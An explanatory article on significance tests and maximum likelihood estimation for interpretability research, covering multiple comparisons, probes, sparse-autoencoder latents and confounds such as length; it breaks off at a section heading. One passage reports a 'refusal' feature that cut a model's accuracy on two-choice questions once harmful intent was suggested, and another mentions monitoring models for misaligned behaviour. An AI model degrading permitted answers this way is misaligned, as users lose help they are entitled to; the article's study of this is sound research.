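# Statistical tests and maximum likelihood estimation for interpretability findings

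## Interpretability findings and the logic of a significance test

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A typical finding is that a certain layer represents the sentiment of a sentence, or that a few components out of hundreds account for most of the network's performance on some task. Researchers reach such claims by searching through very large collections of numbers, and a large enough collection contains patterns by chance. Significance tests and confidence intervals, which date from the 1920s and 1930s, are the standard tools for judging how much of a pattern chance could explain. Many of these tests use estimates from maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. The place of such methods in interpretability is unsettled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*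 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its standards as still evolving and points to recent calls for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

### The salmon scan

Neuroscience met the problem earlier, and its best-known illustration is a fish. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a conference poster, reported putting a dead salmon into a functional MRI scanner, which follows changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must be feeling. Ten seconds of pictures alternated with twelve seconds of rest. (The poster counts 15 photographs and the later journal article 48, which makes no difference to the point.)

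The scanner divides space into small boxes called voxels, and the analysis tests separately whether the signal in each voxel was stronger during the pictures than during rest. The researchers counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce an increase that large less than once in a thousand tries, and if the voxel belonged to a group of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed. Several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

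One in a thousand of 8,064 is about eight, so noise should push about eight voxels over the threshold in a typical scan of this size. Sixteen is more than eight, but the software had also smoothed the image, so neighbouring voxels rose and fell together and false alarms tended to cluster, which makes 16 much less surprising than it looks. The researchers then repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the chance of even a single false alarm anywhere in the image, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels reported. Under either correction no active voxels remained, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%. Both corrections are stricter than the original threshold because they require a signal that would be rare across thousands of tests rather than in just one.

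A human scan has around 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass the same threshold by chance. Many researchers used such thresholds anyway. In their journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of the 260 papers using this kind of analysis in *NeuroImage* in 2008 corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers did.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the comparison to neural networks, where common methods produce plausible findings even from untrained networks.

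### Probes, latents and circuits

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computation but opaque to human readers in raw form. Most interpretability methods are attempts to extract something readable from them.

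A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For example, to find out whether a layer holds information about sentence length, the researcher collects the layer's activations on a few thousand sentences, fits a linear formula that predicts each sentence's length from them, and tests the formula on sentences not used in the fit. If the predictions are good, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes sentence length. According to Barez and colleagues, such studies flourished between 2016 and 2019 and looked for syntactic categories and semantic roles as well as length.

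Unlike probing, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions out of the thousands it has learned. Each direction, together with its strength on each input, is called a latent. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is active, or "fires". When the name seems to fit, they often call the latent a feature of the original network. In an invented example, a latent fires on 60 of 100 positive film reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Whether that gap is large enough to justify calling it the "positive sentiment" feature is a statistical question.

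Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When a statement before the question suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced much of the drop to one "refusal" feature from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE. Artificially suppressing that feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

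A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim performs a task. The standard example is the circuit for indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the keys to", a competent model continues with "Anna". Researchers have attributed this behavior to a small set of attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another.

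Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by interfering with the network. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with an average, or with its value on some other input, and then measure how much the behaviour deteriorates. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on the sentence above and on a twin in which Anna hands over the keys, so that the right answer becomes "Tom", and then copies one component's activation from the twin's run into the original run. If the answer shifts from "Anna" towards "Tom", that component carries information about who is giving and who is receiving. To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remainder reproduces the full network's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *The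 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to cases in which redundant pathways compensate for the missing part, so an important component can seem unimportant.

Mistakes in such work have practical consequences. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour in its models and to catch it during training and deployment.

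### The parts of a test

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60 times in 100 flips. Is it biased?

The estimand, the exact quantity, defined over a stated population, that a study tries to estimate, is the coin's probability of heads. The population is every flip the coin would produce if someone kept tossing it in the same way, and the sample is the 100 flips that took place. The null hypothesis, the statement that the test tries to reject, is that the probability is exactly one half. The effect size is the distance between the probability and one half, and the estimate from the sample is ten percentage points.

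A test also needs a test statistic, a number that grows as the data move away from what the null hypothesis predicts. The distance of the head count from 50 will do, and here it equals 10. The p-value is then the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For the coin that means 60 or more heads, or 40 or fewer:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{100} \approx 0.057$$

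A fair coin would stray this far from 50 in about one experiment out of eighteen.

The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, at or below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the researcher fixes this level in the study's design, before the data are collected, while the p-value is calculated from the data. The coin's p-value is just above the cut-off. One more head, for a total of 61, would have lowered it to 0.035, and the coin would have counted as "significantly" biased.

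The awkwardness has a historical origin. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces the current procedure to two schools that disagreed. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of how strong the evidence was in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for deciding between two hypotheses, with a known error rate over many uses. Researchers now commonly compute Fisher's p-value and use it in Neyman and Pearson's decision rule.

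Such a rule can lead to two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis. With 100 flips, the rule is to reject the null hypothesis at 61 or more heads or at 39 or fewer, which happens 3.5% of the time with a fair coin. This rate is below 5% because the number of heads must be a whole number. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a stated effect is present. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the power is about 46% with 100 flips and about 79% with 200.

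Honestly conducted studies can appear to contradict each other when their power is low, and even when it is fairly good. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of a real effect, each with 80% power. Both reach significance at most 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one does, and readers will tend to report this as a conflict.

A confidence interval gives more information than a decision to reject or not, because it contains every value of the estimand that the test would not have rejected. For 60 heads in 100 flips, the 95% interval runs from 49.7% to 69.7%, so the data are compatible with a fair coin and also with one that lands heads 69% of the time. For 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the observed effect is still ten percentage points, but the interval narrows to roughly 57% to 63% and the p-value drops below one in a billion. The 95% is a property of the procedure, not of any single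 interval. If researchers computed such intervals in many studies whose assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The test for the film-review latent has the same parts. The population is all reviews of a stated kind. The estimand is the share of positive reviews on which the latent fires minus the share of negative reviews on which it fires. The null hypothesis is that this difference is zero.

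### What a p-value is not

People often misread p-values, including people who teach them. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians interpret statistical results. The studies had more than 15,000 participants in total, and the review found persistent misunderstandings in every group. One of the most common is that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

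An example with many coins shows why the p-value is not the probability that a coin is fair. Suppose 9,900 coins are fair and 100 land heads 60% of the time. If each is flipped 100 times and judged by the rule above, about 350 fair coins and 46 biased ones will look biased. All of these roughly 400 coins are "significant at the 0.05 level", yet 88% of them are fair. The p-value is the probability of data like these if the coin is fair. To calculate the probability that the coin is fair given the data, one also needs to know how common biased coins are. The equivalent proportion matters a great deal to a researcher searching thousands of latents, most of which may have nothing to do with sentiment.

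A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of an effect. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presents six principles from the American Statistical Association, including this one, and explains that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. This matters a lot in interpretability, where running another hundred thousand sentences through a network may take little compute. A latent that fires on 50.5% of positive reviews and 49.5% of negative ones will pass any significance test given enough reviews, but it would still be a poor detector of sentiment.

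A large p-value is not evidence that an effect is absent. The coin's p-value of 0.057 is compatible with a fair coin, but a coin with a 60% chance of heads fits the same data better.

The last misreading is to treat a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis in particular. Greenland and colleagues point out that the calculation rests on a whole set of assumptions, including the null hypothesis, and that a small p-value does not show which of them failed. If a series of coin tosses gives a small p-value, the coin may be biased, but the person tossing it may also be able to control how it lands, or may have run the experiment twenty times and reported the best run. The calculation assumes that nobody picked the result for its small p-value, and an uncorrected search breaks that assumption.

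### Where the randomness comes from

Once a trained network's weights are fixed, the same review produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding differences between machines. The network is therefore not random in the way a coin toss is, which raises the question of what "by chance" could mean here.

Chance enters through the choice of inputs. A researcher who tests a latent on 200 reviews could have drawn a different 200, and the counts would have been different. Chance also enters through the network's training, which starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and a different seed gives a network with different internals, even if it behaves much the same. The method of analysis can be another source of chance. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most interpretability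 tools for detection and control, including SAEs and probes, are themselves trained. That training can have a seed too, and a second SAE fitted to the same activations may not contain the latent that made the first SAE interesting.

Analysts choose which layer to examine, how strongly a latent must respond to count as firing, and what to substitute for an ablated component. These choices vary between analysts and affect the results, although they are not random in the way a coin flip is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a neuroimaging study in which research groups given the same dataset and question got different results. An ordinary p-value is computed from one analyst's choices and does not account for the choices other analysts might have made.

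A claim generalises only to the populations the researcher sampled from. Running ten thousand reviews from one website through one network and one SAE can give a very precise estimate of how often one latent fires on that website's reviews, but it doesn't measure how the latent would behave on reviews from elsewhere. The sample size is still one for the claim that networks of this design develop a sentiment feature, no matter how many reviews the researcher uses. To support that claim, researchers have to train several networks from different seeds and look for the feature in each.

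### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Exploratory work looks through data to form a hypothesis, and confirmatory work tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. A field needs both, but problems arise when a researcher uses the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it.

If all 10,000 coins were instead fair and each were flipped 100 times, the luckiest would show around 69 heads. Its p-value would be about 0.0002, and an observer who saw only that coin would be confident that it was biased. In another 100 flips, it would come up heads about 50 times. The same problem arises when a researcher picks, out of thousands of latents, the one that best separates positive from negative reviews. Some of its gap may be real, but the gap will look larger than it is on the reviews used to choose the latent.

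Neuroscientists call this the non-independence error, and Bennett and colleagues distinguish it from the multiple-comparisons problem in their salmon study. Correcting for the number of tests reduces false alarms in a search, but it doesn't fix the inflated effect sizes of whatever the search selects. The error was widespread at the time. Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish* mentions a separate analysis from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which found biases that could distort the conclusions in almost half of the neuroimaging studies it examined from leading journals.

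The simplest remedy is to split the data. Bennett and colleagues allow that a researcher may use a lenient threshold on one half of a dataset to choose a region of the brain, provided that the test of that region uses the other half. Researchers can likewise choose a latent using one set of reviews and test it on a set that nobody has looked at. Preregistration goes further: the researcher writes down the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results. Psychology adopted this reform after many of its published findings failed to replicate. Where neither is possible, researchers should at least disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every analysis they ran, as the ASA statement recommends, because a p-value is nearly uninterpretable when the amount of selection behind it is unknown.

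Much interpretability work is openly exploratory. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published in *Circuits Updates* with the same notice a year later. This is a reasonable way to publish a hypothesis. A confirmatory test of the refusal-feature result would take little extra work. Researchers would first choose the feature and how strongly to suppress it, then write new questions that played no part in the search and count the right answers.

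## Stating the claim as a parameter and estimating it by maximum likelihood

The claim "this latent detects positive sentiment" is too vague to test. The latent might fire on most positive reviews but also on many negative ones, or it might fire on very few reviews, nearly all of them positive. Both could be called detection, but they require different measurements.

The film-review example measures firing, so it needs a rule for when a latent fires. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of which SAE latents are active together, counts a latent as active when its value is above zero. But a latent has a separate value at each token of a review. One workable rule is that the latent fires on a review if its value is above zero on at least one token, though this choice causes problems later. We can define the positive population as all English reviews with four or five stars on a certain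 website, and the negative population as all those with one or two. Three-star reviews are in neither population, so the study's results don't apply to them.

The latent fires with probability $p_1$ on a review drawn at random from the positive population, and with probability $p_0$ on one drawn from the negative population. The estimand is $\delta = p_1 - p_0$, and the null hypothesis is $\delta = 0$. Rejecting the null would support "fires more often on positive reviews", which is a much weaker claim than "detects". A latent with true rates of 60% and 40% is still a bad detector. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that, despite most criticisms, SAEs still have an advantage in discovering concepts, as opposed to detecting them.

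The researcher can also compare the firing rates using odds, which are $p/(1-p)$. The odds of firing are 60 to 40, or 1.5, on positive reviews and 40 to 60, or 0.67, on negative ones. Their ratio is 2.25, and its natural logarithm is 0.81. The odds ratio is less intuitive than a difference of 20 percentage points, but it stays the same when the mix of positive and negative reviews changes. The researcher collected 100 reviews of each kind, so 60% of the reviews on which the latent fires are positive, against 40% of the others. On the website, perhaps 90% of reviews are positive, and at that mix the two shares would be 93% and 86%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 7, while the odds ratio is still 2.25.

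*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) uses this measure on real latents, from a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. For each of 479 latents, the study compared the odds of death when the latent was active with the odds when it was inactive. The 95% interval excluded a ratio of 1 for 385 of them, with higher odds of death for 223 and lower odds for 162. (By chance alone about 24 would pass, so this search too needs a correction.)

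### Likelihood and the best estimate

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one. Suppose the reviews are independent draws, and the latent fires on 60 of the 100 positive ones. Each firing contributes a factor $p$ and each non-firing a factor $1-p$, so

$$L(p) = p^{60}(1-p)^{40}, \qquad \ell(p) = \log L(p) = 60\log p + 40\log(1-p).$$

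Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns a product of a hundred probabilities into a sum and keeps the maximum at the same value of $p$. The log-likelihood is −69.31 at $p = 0.5$ and −67.30 at $p = 0.6$. The difference is 2.01, so the data are $e^{2.01}$, or about 7.5, times as probable if the latent fires 60% of the time as if it fires 50% of the time. This doesn't make a rate of 60% 7.5 times as probable as a rate of 50%, because the likelihood is the probability of the data given $p$.

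The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the value at the peak, where the slope is zero. For $k$ firings in $n$ reviews,

$$\ell'(p) = \frac{k}{p} - \frac{n-k}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \hat p = \frac{k}{n}.$$

The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the only peak. The MLE of a firing rate is therefore the observed share, 0.6 for positive reviews and 0.4 for negative ones. Plugging these estimates into any function of the rates gives that function's MLE, so $\hat\delta = 0.20$ and the estimated log odds ratio is 0.81. The same method works for models where the estimate is not obvious, and it also gives a standard error.

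A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples. It depends on how sharply the log-likelihood is curved at its peak. If the curve is nearly flat there, many values fit almost as well as the best one. Fisher information is the expected curvature, with the sign flipped to make it positive, and for $n$ independent yes-or-no observations it equals

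$$I_n(p) = \frac{n}{p(1-p)}.$$

The approximate standard error of the MLE is one over the square root of the information. For 60 firings in 100 reviews, the information is about 417 and the standard error about 0.049. This is the same as the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, because the information is exactly the reciprocal of the variance of the sample mean, as *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) shows. Information is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and rises as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the example that a fair coin's probability is the hardest to estimate.

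The positive and negative samples are independent, so their variances add. For the difference in firing rates,

$$\text{SE}(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{100}} = 0.069,$$

and the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side, runs from 6 to 34 percentage points. For the log odds ratio the corresponding formula uses the four counts:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60} + \tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{40} + \tfrac{1}{60}} = 0.289.$$

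The interval is $0.811 \pm 0.566$, or 0.25 to 1.38. As an odds ratio, this is 1.28 to 3.96, so the latent's firing could raise the odds of a positive review by as little as 28% or nearly quadruple them.

### Three tests of one hypothesis

Likelihood theory offers three standard ways to test whether the two firing rates are equal.

The Wald test asks how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero. On the log-odds scale, that is 0.811/0.289 = 2.81. The score test works only with the fit under the null hypothesis and asks how steeply the log-likelihood still climbs there, because a steep slope means that the data pull strongly away from the null. For two proportions, it amounts to dividing the difference by a standard error that assumes one common rate. The common rate here is 100 firings in 200 reviews, or 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.0707 and a ratio of 2.83. The likelihood-ratio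 test fits both models and compares the heights of their peaks:

$$T = 2\left[\ell(\hat p_1, \hat p_0) - \ell(\hat p, \hat p)\right].$$

With separate rates, the log-likelihood of all 200 reviews is −134.60. With one common rate it is $200\log 0.5 = -138.63$. The difference is 4.03, so $T = 8.05$.

Turning such statistics into p-values requires knowing how large they get by chance. By Wilks's theorem, if the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, the likelihood ratio statistic $T$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the larger model has extra parameters. Here the larger model has two firing rates and the smaller one has one, so there is one degree of freedom, and $T$ is distributed approximately like the square of a standard normal variable. Under the null hypothesis, it therefore exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of cases and 8.05 in about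 0.45%. The squares of the other two ratios have the same approximate distribution.

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, on the log odds ratio | 7.89 | 0.0050 |
| Wald, on the difference in rates | 8.33 | 0.0039 |
| Score | 8.00 | 0.0047 |
| Likelihood ratio | 8.05 | 0.0045 |

All four results reject equality at the 0.05 level, so the differences between them don't matter here. The two Wald rows use the same data and null hypothesis but give different results, because the Wald test depends on the scale on which the parameter is written. The likelihood ratio test doesn't have this weakness.

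The weakness gets serious when the estimate is near 0 or 1. Suppose a probe classifies all 200 held-out examples correctly. The estimated variance is $1 \times 0 / 200 = 0$, so the Wald interval for its accuracy runs from 100% to 100%, even though a probe with slightly lower accuracy could also get all 200 right. The Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy that the score test would not reject, runs from 98.1% to 100%. It is a good default. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which trains probes to predict a language model's future words from its activations, reports Wilson intervals for every probe accuracy.

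### When Wilks's theorem holds

*Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (Algeri, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) lists five conditions for the chi-square approximation for particle physicists. Each can fail in interpretability.

The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests rely on large-sample approximations, and SAE latents often fire too rarely for these to be accurate. For example, if a latent fires on 10 of 100 positive reviews and on none of 100 negative ones, the estimated odds ratio is infinite, so the Wald test can't be used on that scale. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 14.4, which gives a p-value of 0.00015 under the chi-square approximation. Counting the ways ten firings could fall among the 200 reviews gives the exact p-value, 0.0015, which is ten times larger. The approximation is poor despite the 200 reviews because the latent fired only ten times. When counts are this low,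 an exact test or a simulation is safer.

The true parameter values must not be at the edge of their permitted range. If a model allows latents to fire more on positive reviews but never less, "no difference" is at the edge. When there is truly no difference, the best fit is at the edge half the time and the statistic is zero, so the ordinary chi-square p-value is twice as large as it should be, which makes the test too cautious.

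Different parameter values must also describe different models, a condition called identifiability. A tuned firing threshold violates this condition. Suppose the researcher tries many cut-offs for "active" and keeps the one that best separates the reviews. If sentiment has no effect on the latent, no cut-off is more correct than another, and the largest test statistic across the cut-offs tends to exceed what a chi-square with one degree of freedom would produce. Physicists searching for a particle of unknown mass have the same problem, which they call the look-elsewhere effect.

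The models must be nested, meaning the smaller is a special case of the larger. A probe on layer 10 and a probe on layer 20 are not nested. For such pairs, Algeri and colleagues suggest building a larger model that contains both and testing each probe against it. Finally, one of the models must be correct.

### Probes are maximum likelihood estimates

Training a probe is the same procedure as the calculation above, with more parameters. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's measured performance depends on the probe and the dataset as well as on the network, so the estimand has to include the probe and dataset too. For example, one can estimate how well a linear probe predicts star ratings from layer 12 on this website's reviews.

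A logistic-regression probe assumes that the probability of a positive label $y_i = 1$, given activations $h_i$, is

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h_i + b)}}.$$

The labels are yes-or-no outcomes, so the log-likelihood has the same form as before, except that each review now has its own probability:

$$\ell(w,b) = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\,y_i \log \pi_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\right].$$

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, is this sum divided by $-n$, so minimising it maximises the sum. A logistic probe trained to convergence by cross-entropy, with no penalty, is therefore a maximum likelihood estimate. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) shows that at the optimum the errors $y_i - \pi_i$ are uncorrelated with every input the probe uses. There is generally no formula for the solution, so software finds it iteratively. Standard errors again come from the curvature,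 which is now a matrix.

With a single input that is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if not, the probe reproduces the earlier result. Of the 100 reviews on which the latent fires, 60 are positive, compared with 40 of the other 100. The fitted weight is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.29. The mean cross-entropy falls from 0.693, the value for guessing at even odds, to 0.673. Multiplying that drop of 0.0201 by $2n = 400$ gives the likelihood-ratio statistic of 8.05.

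When the property is a number, such as sentence length, researchers usually fit the probe by least squares. Suppose the property equals $w\cdot h_i + b$ plus independent Gaussian noise with constant variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\ell(w,b) = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2,$$

and whatever $\sigma$ is, the weights that maximise this are the ones that minimise the sum of squares. Least squares is maximum likelihood under Gaussian noise.

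These results assume far more observations than weights. They often fail when the inputs are thousands of activations, as Sur and Candès (2018) show in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*.

### What a penalty changes

In practice most probes carry a penalty on large weights, to keep them from fitting noise. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, minimises

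$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log p(y_i \mid s_i) + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

where $s_i$ is a sentence. The first term is the cross-entropy. The second, the L2 penalty, is $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared weights.

The result is a maximum a posteriori estimate rather than the MLE. It is the most probable value given the data and a prior distribution, which describes which weights were plausible beforehand. By Bayes's rule, the log of that probability is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior, up to a constant. A Gaussian prior centred on zero contributes a term proportional to minus the squared weight, which is the L2 penalty. In the formula above, the prior variance is $1/(2N\alpha)$. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights and corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, so it is popular for picking a few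 latents out of thousands.

The standard error formula for unpenalised weights can mislead when applied to penalised ones. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.5 on the film-review latent's weight, with firing coded as +½ and not firing as −½, lowers the estimate from 0.81 to 0.61. The curvature at the new peak gives a standard error of 0.25, smaller than before, and an interval from 0.12 to 1.10. Someone who believes the prior can read that interval as the range where the weight probably lies. It is misleading as a confidence interval, because if the true value were 0.81, estimates from repeated samples would scatter around 0.61, and the standard error measures only the scatter, not the shift. With an L1 penalty, the estimate is exactly zero in some samples and not in others, so its sampling distribution isn't a bell curve around the true value. Researchers also usually choose the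 strength of the penalty from the data, which adds variation that the formula leaves out.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses L1-penalised logistic regression to find SAE latents that distinguish classes of text. It notes that the coefficients are biased and sensitive to how many latents are in the model, so it refits the model with between 16 and 256 candidates and orders the latents by their median rank across the fits. This gives a more stable ranking, but not a standard error. A researcher can get a standard error by re-estimating the chosen latent's weight, without a penalty, on data that wasn't used to select it.

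### Does the latent add anything beyond length?

Under the rule adopted earlier, a latent fires on a review if it is active on at least one token, so it has more chances to fire on a longer review. A latent that is active on a random 1% of tokens, and has nothing to do with sentiment, will fire on 60% of 91-token reviews and 40% of 51-token reviews. If happy customers write 91 tokens and unhappy ones write 51, this latent will reproduce the whole finding, including its p-value.

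Nested models are the standard way to deal with such a confound. The smaller model predicts sentiment from length alone, the larger one from length and the latent, and the likelihood-ratio test asks whether the latent improves the fit. Suppose the 200 reviews break down like this:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Long | fires on 53 of 70 | fires on 22 of 30 |
| Short | fires on 7 of 30 | fires on 18 of 70 |

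The totals are still 60 and 40, but the latent fires on about three-quarters of long reviews and a quarter of short ones, regardless of sentiment. When the model includes length, the latent's estimated weight is exactly zero, and the statistic falls from 8.05 to 0. If each class had contained 50 long and 50 short reviews, and the latent had fired on 30 of the 50 positive reviews and 20 of the 50 negative reviews at each length, the statistic would have stayed at 8.05. The totals are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish between them.

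A p-value just above the cut-off in a test for length differences between classes is poor evidence that length is balanced. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), which looks for the difficulty level of questions in a model's activations, found a p-value of 0.053 for differences in question length and concluded that length was approximately balanced. The study also compares its probes with classifiers given only the text, which is more convincing. Including length in the statistical model would have removed the need to decide whether it was balanced.

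Di Cicco (2026) controls for length more thoroughly in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The probe uses a model's activations at the end of a programming task's description to predict whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, is 0.881 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.657 for description length alone. After Di Cicco subtracts the part of each activation that length linearly predicts, the probe's AUC is still 0.842. The subtraction removes only linear effects, but three more flexible models given length alone also did no better than 0.657, so length can hardly explain the remaining performance. Task difficulty might explain it, because the 444 tasks range from easy to hard and the comparison doesn't account for difficulty.

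Omitting difficulty from the baseline can matter a great deal. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to predict whether a small model would answer logic questions correctly. On 599 fresh questions, adding activations to a baseline of answer length and the model's confidence raised the AUC by 0.095 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.177). When the baseline also included the depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt, the gain was 0.032 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.098). Another test in the same study held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. So difficulty may account for much of the signal, but apparently not all of it.

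Some studies instead train one probe on the activations and another on the baseline, then subtract the scores. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this and finds that activations beat prompt features by only 2.4 percentage points at predicting whether an answer is correct, but by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model will refuse or make something up. The second result is solid, at about four times the variation between test folds. The first is harder to interpret, because *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that subtracting the scores of separate probes can hide information that the activations add to the baseline. The activations might lack some of the baseline's information but contain new information, and the two effects would then cancel.

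Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is another nested comparison, between a probe on the baseline and a probe on the baseline and the activations together. They measure the gain in cross-entropy on held-out data, so Wilks's theorem doesn't apply, but the gain has a natural unit, the bit. The film-review latent's drop of 0.0201 nats is about 0.03 bits, out of the 1 bit it takes to specify whether a review is positive. The method also changed a conclusion about the language model RoBERTa. Subtracting separate scores had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in its later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from the individual words fades, and the rest persists.

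A confound can also reverse an effect. A latent might fire more on positive reviews among long texts and less among short ones, and a single weight would average the two effects to near zero. An interaction term is an extra input that lets the latent's weight differ between long and short reviews. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, tested this on collections of US congressional bills, built so that the differences between two groups of documents switched direction after 2011. Of the methods they compared, only the one with interactions recovered those differences. Interactions need more data, because an interaction with a rare latent is zero for almost every document.

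### When the model is wrong

A nested test controls only for the variables in the model, and only in the form the model gives them. If the log odds of a positive review level off as length increases but the model assumes a straight line, the latent's coefficient can absorb some of the effect of length.

A model that can't match the truth for any parameter value is misspecified. Maximum likelihood still returns an answer, and with more data the answer still settles down. It settles on the value that makes the model as close as possible to the true distribution $g$, where closeness means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence:

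$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int g(y)\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y;\theta)}\,dy.$$

This is the average amount by which the log-likelihood under the model $f$ falls short of the log-likelihood under the truth. The value $\theta^*$ makes this shortfall as small as the model allows, even when no parameter value matches the truth exactly. *Variational bagging* (2025) calls $\theta^*$ the pseudo-true parameter.

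The usual standard errors are no longer valid, because they rely on an equality that holds only for a correct model: the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, $A$, equals the variance of its slope, $B$, both taken per observation. *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data* (2021) gives the general result, due to Halbert White in 1982:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

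Statisticians call this the sandwich formula and call the standard errors it produces robust. When $A = B$, the formula reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information.

This problem does not arise for a single firing rate estimated from independent reviews, because a variable that can only be 0 or 1 must follow a Bernoulli distribution. It can arise for counts. Suppose a researcher counts the tokens in each review on which the latent is active and fits a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. In 100 reviews the mean is 2, but the latent fires in bursts and the variance is 10. The MLE of the mean is still 2. The ordinary standard error is $\sqrt{2/100} = 0.14$ and the robust one is $\sqrt{10/100} = 0.32$, so the ordinary interval is less than half as wide as it should be.

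Robust standard errors don't correct the model itself. The fitted Poisson model predicts that the latent doesn't fire on 14% of reviews, but with firing this bursty, the true share could easily be 45%. Cui (2026) warns in *The Statistical Compass* that a theorem "may stabilize the wrong object". If the claim is about how often the latent doesn't fire, the researcher needs a different model or should just count the reviews where it doesn't.

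## Why likelihood theory fails for probes with many dimensions

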